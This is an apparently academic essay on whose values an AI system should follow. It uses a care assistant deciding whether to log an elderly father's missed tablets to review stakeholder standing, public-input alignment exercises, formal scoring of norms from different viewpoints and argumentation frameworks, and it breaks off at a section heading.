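Virtual bargaining relies on a model of what absent people want. Levine and colleagues allow a system to fill gaps in its knowledge with reasonable assumptions, but these may be wrong about a particular person. An assistant might assume that a son wants to know about a missed dose when he would rather not have the worry. Levine and colleagues recommend real negotiation for new situations that involve several parties and need a definite agreement. Their formula also rewards a system for asking when it is uncertain, but an assistant that is overconfident about what people want will underestimate the value of asking and seldom ask.

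Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, would rely less on involving people in training and more on making AI accountable to those its decisions affect. They compare AI systems to public health officials, whose controversial decisions people often accept without having voted on them. They think people accept these decisions because democratic institutions oversee the officials and because the officials can give reasons that others can challenge. In the household, the son or the nurse could object to the log rule and get the maker to change it. That corrects a bad guess about how to keep records, but it does little for the father if the assistant has already told his son, wrongly guessing that the father wouldn't mind.

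## Who counts as a stakeholder, and who decides

The son and the nurse can challenge the log rule only if someone has recognised them as people it concerns. A longer list might include the neighbour who keeps a spare key and would have to check on the father after an alert, or later patients whose assistants will learn from this assistant's records. All four positions depend on such a list. Human rights depend on who drafted them, a role on who defined it, a community's norms on whose approval counts, and contractualism on whose complaints a rule must address.

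### Standing, measurement and aggregation

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Seth Baum (2020) criticizes proposals to make an AI act on society's combined ethical views, such as Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition. He argues that society has no single combined view, so designers must decide whose views to include (*standing*), how to identify those views (*measurement*), and how to combine them (*aggregation*).

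His example of standing is a driverless car that learns how to drive from its occupants. They want to arrive quickly, so the car speeds up and pollutes more, and the people who breathe the air have no influence on how it drives. A designer who writes the rules alone is also making a decision about standing, because she gives it only to herself.

Measurement can change the result even after everyone agrees on whose views to include. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, while one that learns from a questionnaire will save energy, and a designer could defend either as following her real view. The father might likewise say that he wants reminders and then switch them off every evening. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses. The estimated rates ran from −6%, which makes the future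 more valuable than the present, to infinity, which makes the future worthless. He attributes much of this range to differences in how researchers measured the preference.

Designers can't leave these decisions to the AI, because whatever process it follows already includes some people and leaves out others. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which in countries such as the United States began with a vote by men.

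### The candidates

A company that follows its market will start with the buyer, here the son. A company that studies how people use its product will add the father. Value-sensitive design, a method of building technology around human values, also counts indirect stakeholders, whom *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025) describes as the large population that a system can affect even if they never interact with it. The neighbour with the key is one of them. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) extends the term to communities and the broader public. Citizens have a further claim if their taxes fund the father's care or their representatives write the privacy law that covers it.

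Future people are the hardest group to include, because nobody can consult them. Baum thinks they also have the most to lose. They could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, and people tend to value future generations less than their own. Designers would have to choose someone to speak for them. Baum raises similar questions about animals and about children, since roughly a quarter of the world's population is under 15. If AI systems ever had standing, their owners could copy them until they outnumbered humans.

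Being affected by a technology may not entitle someone to a say in its design. *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (2026) considers the owner of a for-profit prison whose business a new technology would heavily affect. It argues that the designers owe him the basic protections they owe everyone, but should not value his perspective in the design, because his only interest is financial. It also imagines a divine alien legislator who counts because he has legitimate influence over the technology, even though it doesn't affect him. On this test, the maker of the care assistant could not object to a rule just because alerts cost money to handle. But people will apply the word "legitimate" differently. The son may think that paying for the service gives him a legitimate say, and the father may disagree.

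### Grounds for giving someone more weight

Giving every stakeholder equal weight is the simplest rule, and it protects people whom others would dismiss. But it would count the neighbour's inconvenience as heavily as the father's control over his own body, and five relatives could outvote him about his own tablets.

The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey have defended a different rule, that power over a decision should be proportional to a person's stake in it. This favours the father, but someone has to estimate the stakes, and everyone involved has a reason to exaggerate their own. Giving power to experts favours the nurse, who knows what a missed dose can do, but her expertise doesn't settle how much the father should value his privacy. Giving power to those who will have to answer for any harm favours the nurse and the maker. That responsibility is a good reason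 to let the maker refuse a dangerous rule, but not to let it write every rule, since a company could then increase its control by accepting more liability.

In 1997 the management scholars Ronald Mitchell, Bradley Agle and Donna Wood proposed that managers identify stakeholders by a combination of power, legitimacy and urgency. They compared people with only urgency to mosquitoes buzzing in a manager's ears. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) objects that their typology doesn't explain which of the three should guide a decision, and that stakeholder theory can become "paralytic" without a ranking of whose preferences count.

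A single ranking may be unnecessary if different grounds apply to different parts of a decision. The nurse's expertise could settle which missed doses are dangerous, while the father's stake could give him the main say over who hears about the others. This still leaves room for dispute about which part a question belongs to, since the nurse may regard the son's access to the log as a matter of safety.

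### Why a vote can't settle who may vote

Putting the choice of participants to a vote still requires someone to decide who can vote. Suppose the household votes on whether the nurse should have a say in the log rule, with the father against and the son in favour. If only those two vote, the result is a tie. If the nurse also votes in favour, she wins by two to one, but letting her vote already assumes that she should have a say.

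Political theorists call the question of who is entitled to take part in a democratic decision the boundary problem. Robert Goodin described it in 2007 as the problem of constituting the *demos*, the group that has this entitlement. A vote on who belongs to the demos needs voters, and choosing those voters would take an earlier vote, and so on without end.

Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, says that theorists who see democracy as a way of combining interests usually include everyone whose interests the decision affects. Goodin found this answer circular. A household rule that sends the neighbour round after every missed dose affects her a great deal, while a rule with no alerts hardly affects her. Whether she should have a say therefore depends on which rule wins, and that may depend on whether she has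 a say. Goodin concluded that a consistent version must include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which in politics means nearly everyone on Earth. David Owen (2012), in *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, defends the narrower version that includes only people whom the decision actually affects.

In *Defining the demos*, Ben Saunders argues that basing the vote on interests misunderstands democracy. He thinks democratic procedures express people's agency, so only agents can have a vote, and not everyone with interests is an agent. A group may run its own affairs as long as it doesn't injure outsiders. On this view, infants and future people need limits on what voters may do to them more than they need votes. This makes it less important who can vote, but someone still has to decide what counts as an injury.

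Lippert-Rasmussen and Bengtson (2021), in *The Problem(s) of Constituting the Demos*, deny that the endless series of votes supposedly needed to settle who may vote is a real obstacle. Suppose a monarch sets up fair rules for voting and deliberation just before he resigns, and the people then use them to reach a unanimous decision. The decision is democratic even though nobody voted on the rules. The membership of a democratic group can therefore have an undemocratic origin. The harder question is who ought to belong, and they think the answer depends on what makes democracy desirable.

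This argument helps anyone who wants the public to shape an AI's norms, because it allows a company to start the process without a mandate. But the monarch in the example gives up his power, which a company does not do if it consults people and keeps the right to overrule them.

### How researchers and companies have chosen

The largest exercise so far is the Moral Machine, a website that from 2016 showed visitors a driverless car about to crash and asked whom it should spare. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues reported collecting about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. Visitors generally preferred to save humans over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old, although the preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly Asian countries. Anyone online could take part, so people without internet access were missing and young, educated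 men were overrepresented. The visitors' decisions were not binding, and a German government commission had already rejected choosing between victims by age. Awad and colleagues discussed how this conflicted with the visitors' preference for the young.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected much more detailed data from far fewer people for PRISM, a dataset they released in 2024. It covers 1,500 participants born in 75 countries, who completed a survey, talked with language models and scored the replies. The researchers recruited representative samples in Britain and the United States and linked every score to the participant's profile. The ranking of the models depended on which group's scores they counted. Nearly all the conversations were in English, so PRISM contains little evidence about people who don't speak it. A developer who trains on the dataset still has to choose whose scores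 to use.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked the public to write the norms for an AI model. About 1,000 American adults used Polis, an online platform where people propose statements and vote on one another's. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. Anthropic turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of the public's version overlapped with the company's own, and it put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. In Anthropic's tests, the resulting model showed less social bias than one trained on the company's version and was about equally capable. Only Americans took part, although people all over the world use Anthropic's models. The organisers also decided which statements to remove and how to word the rest, and Anthropic decided what to do with the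 result. When it released Claude 3 in 2024, Anthropic said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) applied public input to the Model Spec. The company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of five to 20 prompts and explained their rankings. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and a reasoning model separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec.

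The 80% figure may overstate agreement with the Spec. OpenAI warns that the ranker may have agreed with people partly because its earlier training included data on human preferences. Participants had to read English, and about a third lived in the United States, roughly eight times the country's share of the world's population. They also ranked the responses without weighing one principle against another, for example a wish for erotica against children's safety. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. The company never asked participants whether the final wording matched what they meant. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, so the public has the least influence over the rules that no user can override.

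In January 2026, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues published *CoVal*, which includes more of what the same participants had written. For each prompt, people had rated criteria for a good response and could add their own. The full dataset keeps about 15,000 criteria, including ones that conflict. A shorter version keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, chosen mainly for their high ratings. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full list included a request to explain the relevant Islamic context, which participants who saw the prompt rated positively on average. The short list omits that request but keeps one to mention gender equality. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant perspectives among the participants.

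Small groups also leave people out before anyone summarises their views. An average of about 17 people worked on each prompt. If OpenAI had assigned them at random, a view held by one person in 50 would have had no representative on about 70% of the prompts.

OpenAI has continued to support the approach, writing in 2026 that it was investing in such public feedback mechanisms to help keep humanity in control of how AI is used and how its behaviour is shaped. So far the company has kept control and used the people it consults as advisers.

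### What talk of "human values" hides

The same problem arises in ordinary training, where no consultation is announced. Arzberger, Buijsman and colleagues (2024), in *Nothing Comes Without Its World*, examined reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies often describe as aligning a model with human values. The feedback comes from particular people. According to the paper's summary of the companies' own 2022 reports, about half of OpenAI's annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi and about half were aged 25 to 34, while 68% of Anthropic's were white. Arzberger and colleagues conclude that describing the values as universal hides this choice of people and presents the opinions of a few as everyone's.

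Arzberger and colleagues argue that a more representative sample would not be enough, because annotators judge from situations that the data don't record. In their hypothetical example, someone under acute stress prefers a comforting answer about coping with stress to a practical one. A model trained on that choice then learns that people generally prefer comfort to advice. The researchers want developers to record annotators' situations and reasons along with their choices, and to keep asking users after release. This would make the choice of whom to ask easier to inspect, but it would cost more and require a great deal of personal information. In the household, it could mean asking the father why he wants a missed dose kept quiet, and then storing his answer.

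Every method involves some choice about who counts, as Baum points out, even if it ignores public opinion. Arzberger and colleagues also have to make this choice. They say that values vary with the situation but still need a normative basis, such as utilitarianism, in which every sentient creature's happiness counts. That basis also settles who counts. The need to choose doesn't excuse hiding the choice. If a maker publishes its list of stakeholders and its reasons, a neighbour who was left out can object, which she can't do if it says only that its assistant respects human values.

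### What would show that one way of including people is better

Baum gives three reasons why designers might build an AI on society's views. One is that they would rather not wrestle with ethics themselves, which is no reason to prefer one way of including people over another. Another is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them, and the third is that a large group tends to reach better answers than a few designers. These last two reasons call for different evidence. The claim about better answers needs a standard of "better" that doesn't come from the group, since otherwise the group would be judging its own answers.

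Safety is such a standard for part of the tablets dispute. A care service could ask a panel of patients and a mixed panel of patients, relatives and nurses to each write a rule for missed doses, then assign the two rules to households at random. If the mixed panel's rule led to fewer wrong prescriptions, and patients were no more likely to stop confiding in the assistant, that would be good evidence for including relatives and nurses in this decision. If both panels wrote the same rule, the choice of panel wouldn't matter much here.

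Fairness is harder to test, but researchers can check whether a norm is acceptable to people who had no part in writing it. PRISM links each score to a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can let one group choose the best model and then see how everyone else rated it. The 2026 OpenAI study asked 685 of its original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries to rank new responses. In both groups, people preferred the response that scored higher on the original participants' criteria a little over 60% of the time. This suggests that the criteria predict newcomers' preferences about as well as those of the people who wrote them. However, the criteria were far from reliable for any individual, and the newcomers had no chance to reject them.

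A good method should also be hard to rig. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could bias an AI by changing the society whose values it combines, in the extreme case through fertility policy or genocide. On a smaller scale, the son could enrol three cousins as "family carers" before a vote on the log. Researchers could test for this by adding and removing participants like these and measuring how much the rule changes.

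None of these tests can determine how much a wrong prescription matters compared with a lost confidence, so people who weigh them differently may draw different conclusions from the same trial. Tests of acceptance are also limited because researchers must first decide whose acceptance to measure. Researchers can at least include people the original exercise left out, such as those who don't read English, and report their answers separately.

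## Modelling how a norm looks from someone else's viewpoint

After a maker decides that the father, the son and the nurse all count, its assistant still has to estimate what each of them would think of a rule. It needs these estimates to simulate a bargain between them or anticipate their complaints. Researchers who study multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs or people interact, have turned this task into a calculation.

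### Scoring a norm for one person

In *Value alignment*, Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021) describe the world as a set of states connected by actions. A norm changes which state an action leads to. Without an income tax, a worker's savings grow by her full salary on payday, but under a 20% tax they grow by only 80% of it. People can judge the norm by the states it leads to.

The definition takes one person and one value at a time. For every step from one state to the next, a number between −1 and +1 expresses how much the person prefers the later state, judged by that value. The norm's alignment with the value is the average of these numbers over every step in every possible course of events. If there are too many courses to list, Sierra and colleagues propose averaging over a random sample.

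Suppose the rule is to log every missed dose. Either the father takes his tablet (one step), or he skips it and the assistant logs the missed dose, then the nurse persuades him to start again (two steps). The nurse and the father both judge these three steps by safety. She gives them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, so the rule's average score is 0.4 for her. The tablets make him dizzy, so he gives the same steps −0.2, 0 and −0.4, and the average is −0.2 for him.

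Sierra and colleagues accept that a norm's alignment is subjective in this sense, but their definition assumes somebody already has the father's numbers. It also gives all courses of events equal weight, so a rare accident counts as much as an ordinary day, though they suggest using probabilities where these are available.

### Scoring it from another person's viewpoint

In 2023 Nieves Montes, working with Osman and Sierra, addressed both problems under the name "perspective-dependent value alignment". Their formula scores only the final outcomes and weights each one by its probability:

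alignment of norms N with value v, from perspective P = Σ p(z) × f(z)

The sum covers every possible outcome z, and p(z) is the probability of that outcome if the norms are in force. The *semantics function* f scores an outcome from −1 (strongly opposes the value) to +1 (strongly satisfies it). The perspective affects f because P may interpret the value differently and may know different facts.

People can interpret equality in different ways. One semantics function uses the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income, and scores an outcome as 1 minus twice the index. Another divides the lowest income by the highest, doubles the result and subtracts 1. If two people earn 2 and 6, the Gini index is 0.25, so the first function gives +0.5, while the second gives −0.33. Two people who both care about equality and know both incomes can therefore disagree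 about whether the outcome is fair.

The score can also change with what the stakeholder believes about the facts. Suppose the assistant expects that under the log rule the father will take his tablet on 70% of days and openly skip it on 20%. On the remaining 10% he will drop it in the bin, and the log will show it as taken. The nurse's reading of safety gives +1 to a tablet taken, +0.5 to a skipped dose she knows about and −1 to one she doesn't. On the true facts, the rule scores 0.7 + 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.7 by her reading. But she believes he took the tablets he threw away, so from her viewpoint those days also score +1 and the rule scores 0.9.

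The higher number correctly describes how the rule looks to her, but it is higher because the log has misled her. An assistant that chose rules by how they look to each person would have a reason to keep people uninformed. To guard against this, it would also have to apply the nurse's reading to the true facts.

### The steps of the calculation

Montes and colleagues wrote the procedure as a program for a software agent whose beliefs are explicit logical statements. The agent works as follows.

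1. It adds the proposed norms to the existing rules and gives them higher priority.
2. It builds a game tree from the combined rules. Each branch is a choice that somebody could make or a chance event, and each endpoint is an outcome.
3. It assigns everyone a payoff at each endpoint and works backwards from the end, assuming that people will choose whatever pays them best given what the others will do later. This gives a probability for each branch. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the outcome at its end.
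4. At each outcome, it sets its own beliefs aside, adopts the beliefs it attributes to the other person, and scores the outcome by that person's reading of the value. It multiplies the score by the outcome's probability, adds the result to a running total, and restores its own beliefs before moving on.

The fourth step requires *theory of mind*, the ability to estimate what another agent believes and values. The assistant could repeat the switch to estimate how the nurse thinks the father sees the log rule. That might help it predict whether she will defend the rule or quietly stop using it. But each extra layer is a guess about a guess, and any error in the inner guess carries over.

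### Two fishers and three sets of rules

Montes and colleagues illustrate the procedure with two fishers, Alice and Bob, who compete for spots with different yields. Under the default rules, they may fight over a spot. Under "first in time", whoever gets to a spot first has the right to it. Under "first to announce", Alice may claim a spot in advance and keeps the right to it as long as she goes there.

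Alice scores each set of rules by five values, first from her own viewpoint and then from the one she attributes to Bob. She assumes that they agree on three of the values. Power means winning fights and races, benevolence means that none take place, and conformity means going to the spot one has announced. She thinks they interpret equality and achievement differently. She measures equality by the Gini index, and thinks he compares the lower income with the higher. She measures achievement by her catch as a share of what the best spot yields, and thinks he measures it by how far his earnings exceed hers. She also assumes that when they fish at different spots, he equates her earnings with her spot's yield and overlooks her travel costs.

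The table gives Alice's own score first and her estimate of Bob's second.

| Value | Default rules | First in time | First to announce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | 0.50 / −0.51 | 0.76 / −0.15 | 0.84 / 0.00 |
| Achievement | 0.48 / 0.09 | 0.57 / 0.19 | 1.00 / −0.87 |
| Power | 0.13 / −0.13 | −0.24 / 0.23 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Benevolence | −0.02 / −0.02 | −1.00 / −1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Conformity | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.00 |
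| Total | 1.09 / −0.57 | 0.09 / −0.73 | 3.84 / 0.13 |

The benevolence scores depend on the predicted probability of a fight or a race. The first-in-time rule always leads to a race, so it scores −1. The default rules score −0.02, meaning that a fight or a race occurs in about 51% of the predicted play. Bob scores 0 on conformity under every set of rules because he never gets to announce anything and so has no promise to keep.

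Alice concludes that she should propose the "first to announce" norm. It is by far the best option for her, and it has the highest total in her estimate of Bob's view. It also lets her pick the best spot every time.

### How much depends on the weights

The totals treat all five values as equally important. Montes and colleagues chose equal weights only for illustration, and they note that Alice could weight the values differently. Without weights, she can't rank the sets of rules for Bob at all, because for any two sets, each does better than the other on at least one of his values.

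Her conclusion about Bob depends on that choice. If benevolence has weight w and every other value keeps a weight of 1, his total is w − 0.87 for first to announce and 0.27 − w for first in time. The two are equal when w is 0.57, so if Bob gives avoiding fights and races less weight than that, his best rule is first in time. If achievement instead has more than about 1.73 times the weight of each of the other values, he prefers the default rules to first to announce.

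Alice's own preference is far more stable. She would switch from "first to announce" to the default rules only if power mattered about 22 times as much to her as each of the other values. The result about Bob is fragile, and it depends on his weights, which Alice has to guess.

Comparing her totals with his is also risky. Two people with positive earnings can't produce a Gini index above 0.5, so Alice's formula never gives equality a negative score, while the formula she attributes to Bob can reach −1. Some of the gap between 3.84 and 0.13 therefore comes from the difference between the formulas. If an assistant added up such scores for a father and a son, the person whose formula had the wider range would have more influence on the sum.

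Nobody checked Alice's estimates against a real person. The example shows that the program runs and that a change of viewpoint can reorder the rules, but it isn't evidence that an AI system can estimate a person's viewpoint correctly.

### What stays fixed when the viewpoint changes

Only the reading of the value and the facts change with the viewpoint. The agent always uses its own forecast, so the method leaves out a common kind of disagreement, about what will happen. The father may oppose the log because he expects it to end with his son moving him into a care home, while the nurse thinks this very unlikely. They disagree about p(z), but the assistant would score both views with its own estimate. Montes and colleagues say the program could easily use other people's forecasts instead, but the agent would need much more information about them.

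The forecast also leaves out the values the agent is scoring. It assumes that people pursue their payoffs, which Montes and colleagues treat as financial. An Alice who cared deeply about equality might sometimes let Bob have the better spot, but the game predicts she won't. They leave this problem to later work. It is a serious gap for the household, because a man who skips his heart tablets to avoid dizziness isn't pursuing a financial payoff.

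Averaging can also hide a rare disaster. If a rule leads to a death once in a thousand cases and a death scores −1, that death lowers the average by only 0.001. Montes and colleagues suggest that giving very bad outcomes extra weight may be better in some settings. Someone would have to choose how much weight, and the father and the nurse might choose differently.

Someone has to write the semantics functions and the rules about what others believe. In the fishing example, the researchers wrote them by hand for one small setting. A household assistant would need them for every family, written by hand or learned from how people talk and behave.

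### Scores do not choose the norm

Even perfect scores would not be enough to determine what the assistant should do. If the log rule scores 0.9 from the nurse's viewpoint and −0.2 from the father's, the formula does not specify whose score matters. Montes and colleagues designed the method to help agents negotiate over norms by showing each agent which proposals the others might accept. They say that whether the resulting norms favour some agents depends on how the negotiation works and how much power each agent has in it.

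Supporters of all four positions could therefore use the method. A contractualist could look for the person with the strongest complaint, while someone who favours norms fixed by role could use the scores to decide how to explain a rule to people who dislike it. Combining the scores into one decision would also require weights or a vote.

### Different readings or different weights

In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) make nearly the opposite assumption about why people disagree. They assume that people in a society largely agree about what each value means but differ in how important they think it is. Their method learns one shared scoring of behaviour for each value, then sorts people into groups and learns a set of weights for each group. One group might give safety 0.7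 and privacy 0.3, while another does the reverse.

*Coherence* measures how much people agree about what a value means. Each person compares pairs of possible behaviours on a single value, such as safety. Coherence is 1 minus the average share of pairs on which a person differs from the shared ranking. Suppose four people compare ten pairs each and differ from the shared ranking on 0, 1, 1 and 4 of them. The average disagreement is 15%, so the coherence is 0.85. Under this method, coherence should be close to 1.

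Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues cite medicine as a field with near-consensus on meaning. The tablets case casts some doubt on this, since the nurse is thinking of a heart attack and the father of a fall on the stairs. If both call their concern "safety", adjusting weights won't represent their disagreement correctly. An assistant that assumed a shared meaning would probably conclude that the father doesn't care much about safety.

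Their approach does have a practical advantage, because it learns from comparisons that people can make without writing a formula. The assistant could also use it to find out which kind of disagreement it faces. It could ask the father and the nurse separately which of two days was safer, not which they would prefer. If they agree about that and still disagree about the log, they differ in their weights. The drawback is that the method gives each person the weights of a group, so someone with unusual priorities gets those of the closest group.

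### Inferring one person's values from conversation

Neither approach shows that an AI system can learn what a particular person values from ordinary contact. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) tested whether one can, with 20 people who chatted for about a month with a chatbot that acted like a curious friend. A language model then used each person's chats to fill in a 57-question survey on 19 of Schwartz's values as that person. The participants had answered the same survey themselves.

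The inferred scores matched people's own exactly 30.1% of the time and were within one point on the six-point scale 63.6% of the time. If both sets of answers were random and spread evenly over the scale, those figures would be about 17% and 44%. The rank correlation was about 0.58, where 1 would mean the same ordering and 0 no relation. The model did better than random guessing, but an assistant that acted on its inferences would often be wrong about a particular value. The participants were in their twenties, so the result may not carry over to an elderly man.

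One participant rated the security of his country 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because it took his silence on the subject as indifference. When he saw the model's explanation, he began to doubt his own answer, which Yun and colleagues attribute to people's tendency to defer to machines. Similarly, the assistant might assume that a father who never talks about privacy doesn't mind who hears about his tablets, and then persuade him that this is what he thinks.

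Surveys also record people's values imperfectly. One participant found that she had misread some of the questions and that the model's answers fitted her better. When participants compared two unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 chose the one from their own survey and five chose the model's.

People may also accept an inaccurate account of their views. Yun and colleagues had a model answer personal questions in each participant's voice, and the participants rated how much the answers sounded like them. Answers based on the chats scored 77% on average, and answers based on randomly chosen values scored 51%. Participants said some random answers were so general that they could suit almost anyone. A father's agreement with the assistant's summary of his views is therefore only weak evidence that the summary is right.

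### One person, several sets of values

The values a person expresses also depend on who they are talking to. For *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) collected 79 chat logs from 18 people, each log covering one relationship or group. A language model rated each conversation for ten Schwartz values, and the researchers combined the ratings into a separate profile for each relationship.

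They then tested whether the profiles could identify which relationship a new conversation came from. The odds of a correct match were twice those expected by chance, which would raise the success rate from 25% to about 40% for someone with four relationships. Before seeing any results, participants had also recorded how they thought their values differed between relationships. Their answers agreed with the inferred differences more often than chance, with an odds ratio of 1.78. Both effects are real but modest, and the sample is small.

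Koo and colleagues don't treat any of a person's profiles as more authentic than the others, which is awkward for a formula that gives each person one perspective. The father may speak mostly about independence with his son and mostly about staying well with the nurse. An assistant that hears both conversations has two candidate viewpoints for the same man, and an assistant that hears only its own conversations with him has a third. Asking him directly about the log would be safer than choosing one of these viewpoints.

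The study also suggests a remedy for the mistake about silence. The researchers let their model answer "no data" when a conversation contained no evidence about a value. In early trials without that option, models gave low ratings to values that people hadn't discussed. An assistant could treat "no data" on privacy as a reason to ask the father, whereas it could mistake a low score for his answer.

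### Predicting what most people think

AI systems are much better at predicting a group's judgment. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used 555 everyday scenarios, such as reading in church or crying on a bus. 555 Americans had rated how appropriate the behaviour was from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings for each scenario. The researchers asked four language models to predict the average rating, then compared each model's error with how far each person's ratings were from that average.

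GPT-4.5 was closer to the average than any of the 555 people, with a mean error of 0.68 points. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each closer than at least 98% of them. The comparison favours the models, because they were trying to predict the average while the people were giving their own judgments. A participant who sincerely disagreed with the majority counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are reporting what they think the shared standard is.

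The average is also a poor substitute for an individual's own view. Every participant's ratings were further from the average than GPT-4.5's predictions were, so even a perfect prediction of the average would have missed each person's own ratings by more than 0.68 points. An assistant that predicts the average well could tell the father what most Americans would think of reporting a missed dose and still misjudge what he thinks.

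The models' errors were also correlated (0.29 to 0.60), so when one overestimated how appropriate something was, the others often did too. Three of the four rated reading in church well below the human average of 6.4, perhaps because they overlooked hymns and scripture. An assistant that checked its judgment with a second model might therefore get confident agreement with a wrong answer. The data cover only the United States, and newer models have since replaced all four, so the particular errors may have changed.

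Predicting how people respond when someone breaks a norm seems to be harder. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) found that language models predict that people will be more punitive and more eager to intervene than they are. Open-source models overestimated observers' anger by up to 27%. Commercial models did better on some measures but overestimated contempt towards strangers and distant acquaintances by up to 18%. Every model's responses also varied less than real people's. An assistant with the same biases may expect the son to be furious about a secret he would accept, and may overlook the unusual son who would rather not know.

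### Whether the estimates hold together

A system's estimate of someone's beliefs should also fit its predictions of what that person will do. Suppose an assistant infers that the father skipped his tablet because he believes it makes him dizzy. If it then predicts that a man with that belief would take the tablet, its inference doesn't explain his behaviour. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (2026) applies this kind of check to an older OpenAI model in two artificial settings.

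The stricter version of the check uses Bayes' rule. The probability that someone holds a belief, given what they did, should be proportional to how likely the action would be if they held it, multiplied by how likely the belief was beforehand. The study calculates what the model should infer from the model's own predictions of action, then compares this with what it does infer. A more lenient version requires only that the model predict the original action when researchers give it the belief it inferred. The study's title states its conclusion about GPT-4o. Newer models may pass, but the check is useful for any model because it doesn't require knowing what the person really believes.

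### Learning norms from what people say

When people state the norms they want, an AI doesn't need to infer their values. But their statements can conflict, because people change their minds and add exceptions. The system in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) works out one person's current norms from a series of such statements. It treats sharing information about someone as forbidden unless that person has permitted it.

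A permission holds until the person states a prohibition that is at least as broad. A prohibition that is narrower, or that only partly overlaps the permission, creates an exception whether it came before or after the permission. Suppose the father says on Monday, "Don't share my medical information," and on Tuesday, "You may discuss my health with the nurse." The assistant may now discuss it with her, because the broad prohibition came first. If he has also said at any point, "Don't mention my dizziness to the nurse," that topic remains off limits. If he repeats on Friday that nobody should get his medical information, the assistant may no longer discuss his health with the nurse.

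Olson and colleagues tested the system on 1,536 short dialogues that covered the possible kinds of conflict, and it answered all of them correctly. They wrote the dialogues themselves, in simple sentences about liking things such as juice or soda, and the only action at issue was sharing those preferences. The result confirms that the rules work as intended, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system would handle a tired man muttering that his son needn't hear about every little thing.

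The researchers also distinguish what someone says from what they believe. A patient who says "do not share my medical records" may be happy for her mother to know about a prescription but not have thought to mention it. The system will not tell her mother until the patient gives permission. This caution suits secrets but would be dangerous in an emergency, unless the designers add an exception that was never stated.

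The system uses norms only to block actions. If the father says that the assistant *must* tell the nurse about missed doses, the system is allowed to tell her, but the norm doesn't make it do so. The nurse's demand for a complete log requires the assistant to act, so these rules could permit the log but couldn't ensure that anyone keeps it.

Olson and colleagues acknowledge that the system can't weigh the norms of several people. When someone asks about a user's preferences, it consults only that user's norms. In the household, the father would therefore decide everything about the tablets, and "tell me" from his son would have no effect. Many people would find that reasonable for a competent adult's health. But the designers made that choice when they decided whose statements the system would check, and the nurse, who needs the log to treat the father safely, has no way to object. To take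 her objection into account, a system would need rules for conflicts between people as well as for one person's changes of mind, which proposals such as the Jiminy adviser aim to provide.

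## Settling conflicting stakeholder norms by formal argument

The Jiminy adviser tries to settle conflicts between people's norms by examining how their reasons bear on one another, rather than by counting the people on each side. It uses formal argumentation, a field between logic and artificial intelligence in which researchers represent a dispute as a set of arguments and calculate which ones to accept.

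### Which arguments survive

The computer scientist Phan Minh Dung published the basic theory in 1995. His framework contains only a set of arguments and a list of which argument attacks which. Suppose the dispute over the father's missed dose consists of three arguments:

- A: The assistant should log the missed dose, because otherwise the nurse may ask the doctor for stronger tablets.
- B: It should leave the dose out, because the father spoke in confidence and his son might read the log.
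- C: Only the nurse can open the log.

A and B attack each other because the assistant can't follow both. C attacks B by removing the reason for it, and nothing attacks C.

In Dung's theory, people can accept a set of arguments together if no argument in the set attacks another and the set contains a reply to every outside argument that attacks a member. Dung calls such a set *admissible*. The set {A, C} is admissible, but no set containing B is, because no argument answers C. A simple procedure gives the same result. It starts with the arguments that nothing attacks, adds the ones they defend, and repeats until there is nothing left to add. Here it adds C and then A, and the final set is called the *grounded extension*.

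The number of supporters makes no difference. If the father, his brother and two neighbours all put forward B, it is still one argument, and C still defeats it.

If the son could read the log, C would drop out, leaving A and B attacking each other. The grounded extension would then be empty. {A} and {B} would both be *preferred extensions*, which are admissible sets that would stop being admissible if any arguments were added, and nothing in the theory favors one over the other.

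Dung's theory also treats weak arguments the same as strong ones. If the son claims that the nurse sells her patients' records and nobody replies, the claim defeats whatever it attacks. Someone must therefore decide which arguments to admit. The parties are also not equal just because the theory ignores how many people support each argument, since a company with a legal department can write more objections than a retired man can answer.

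### What each audience accepts

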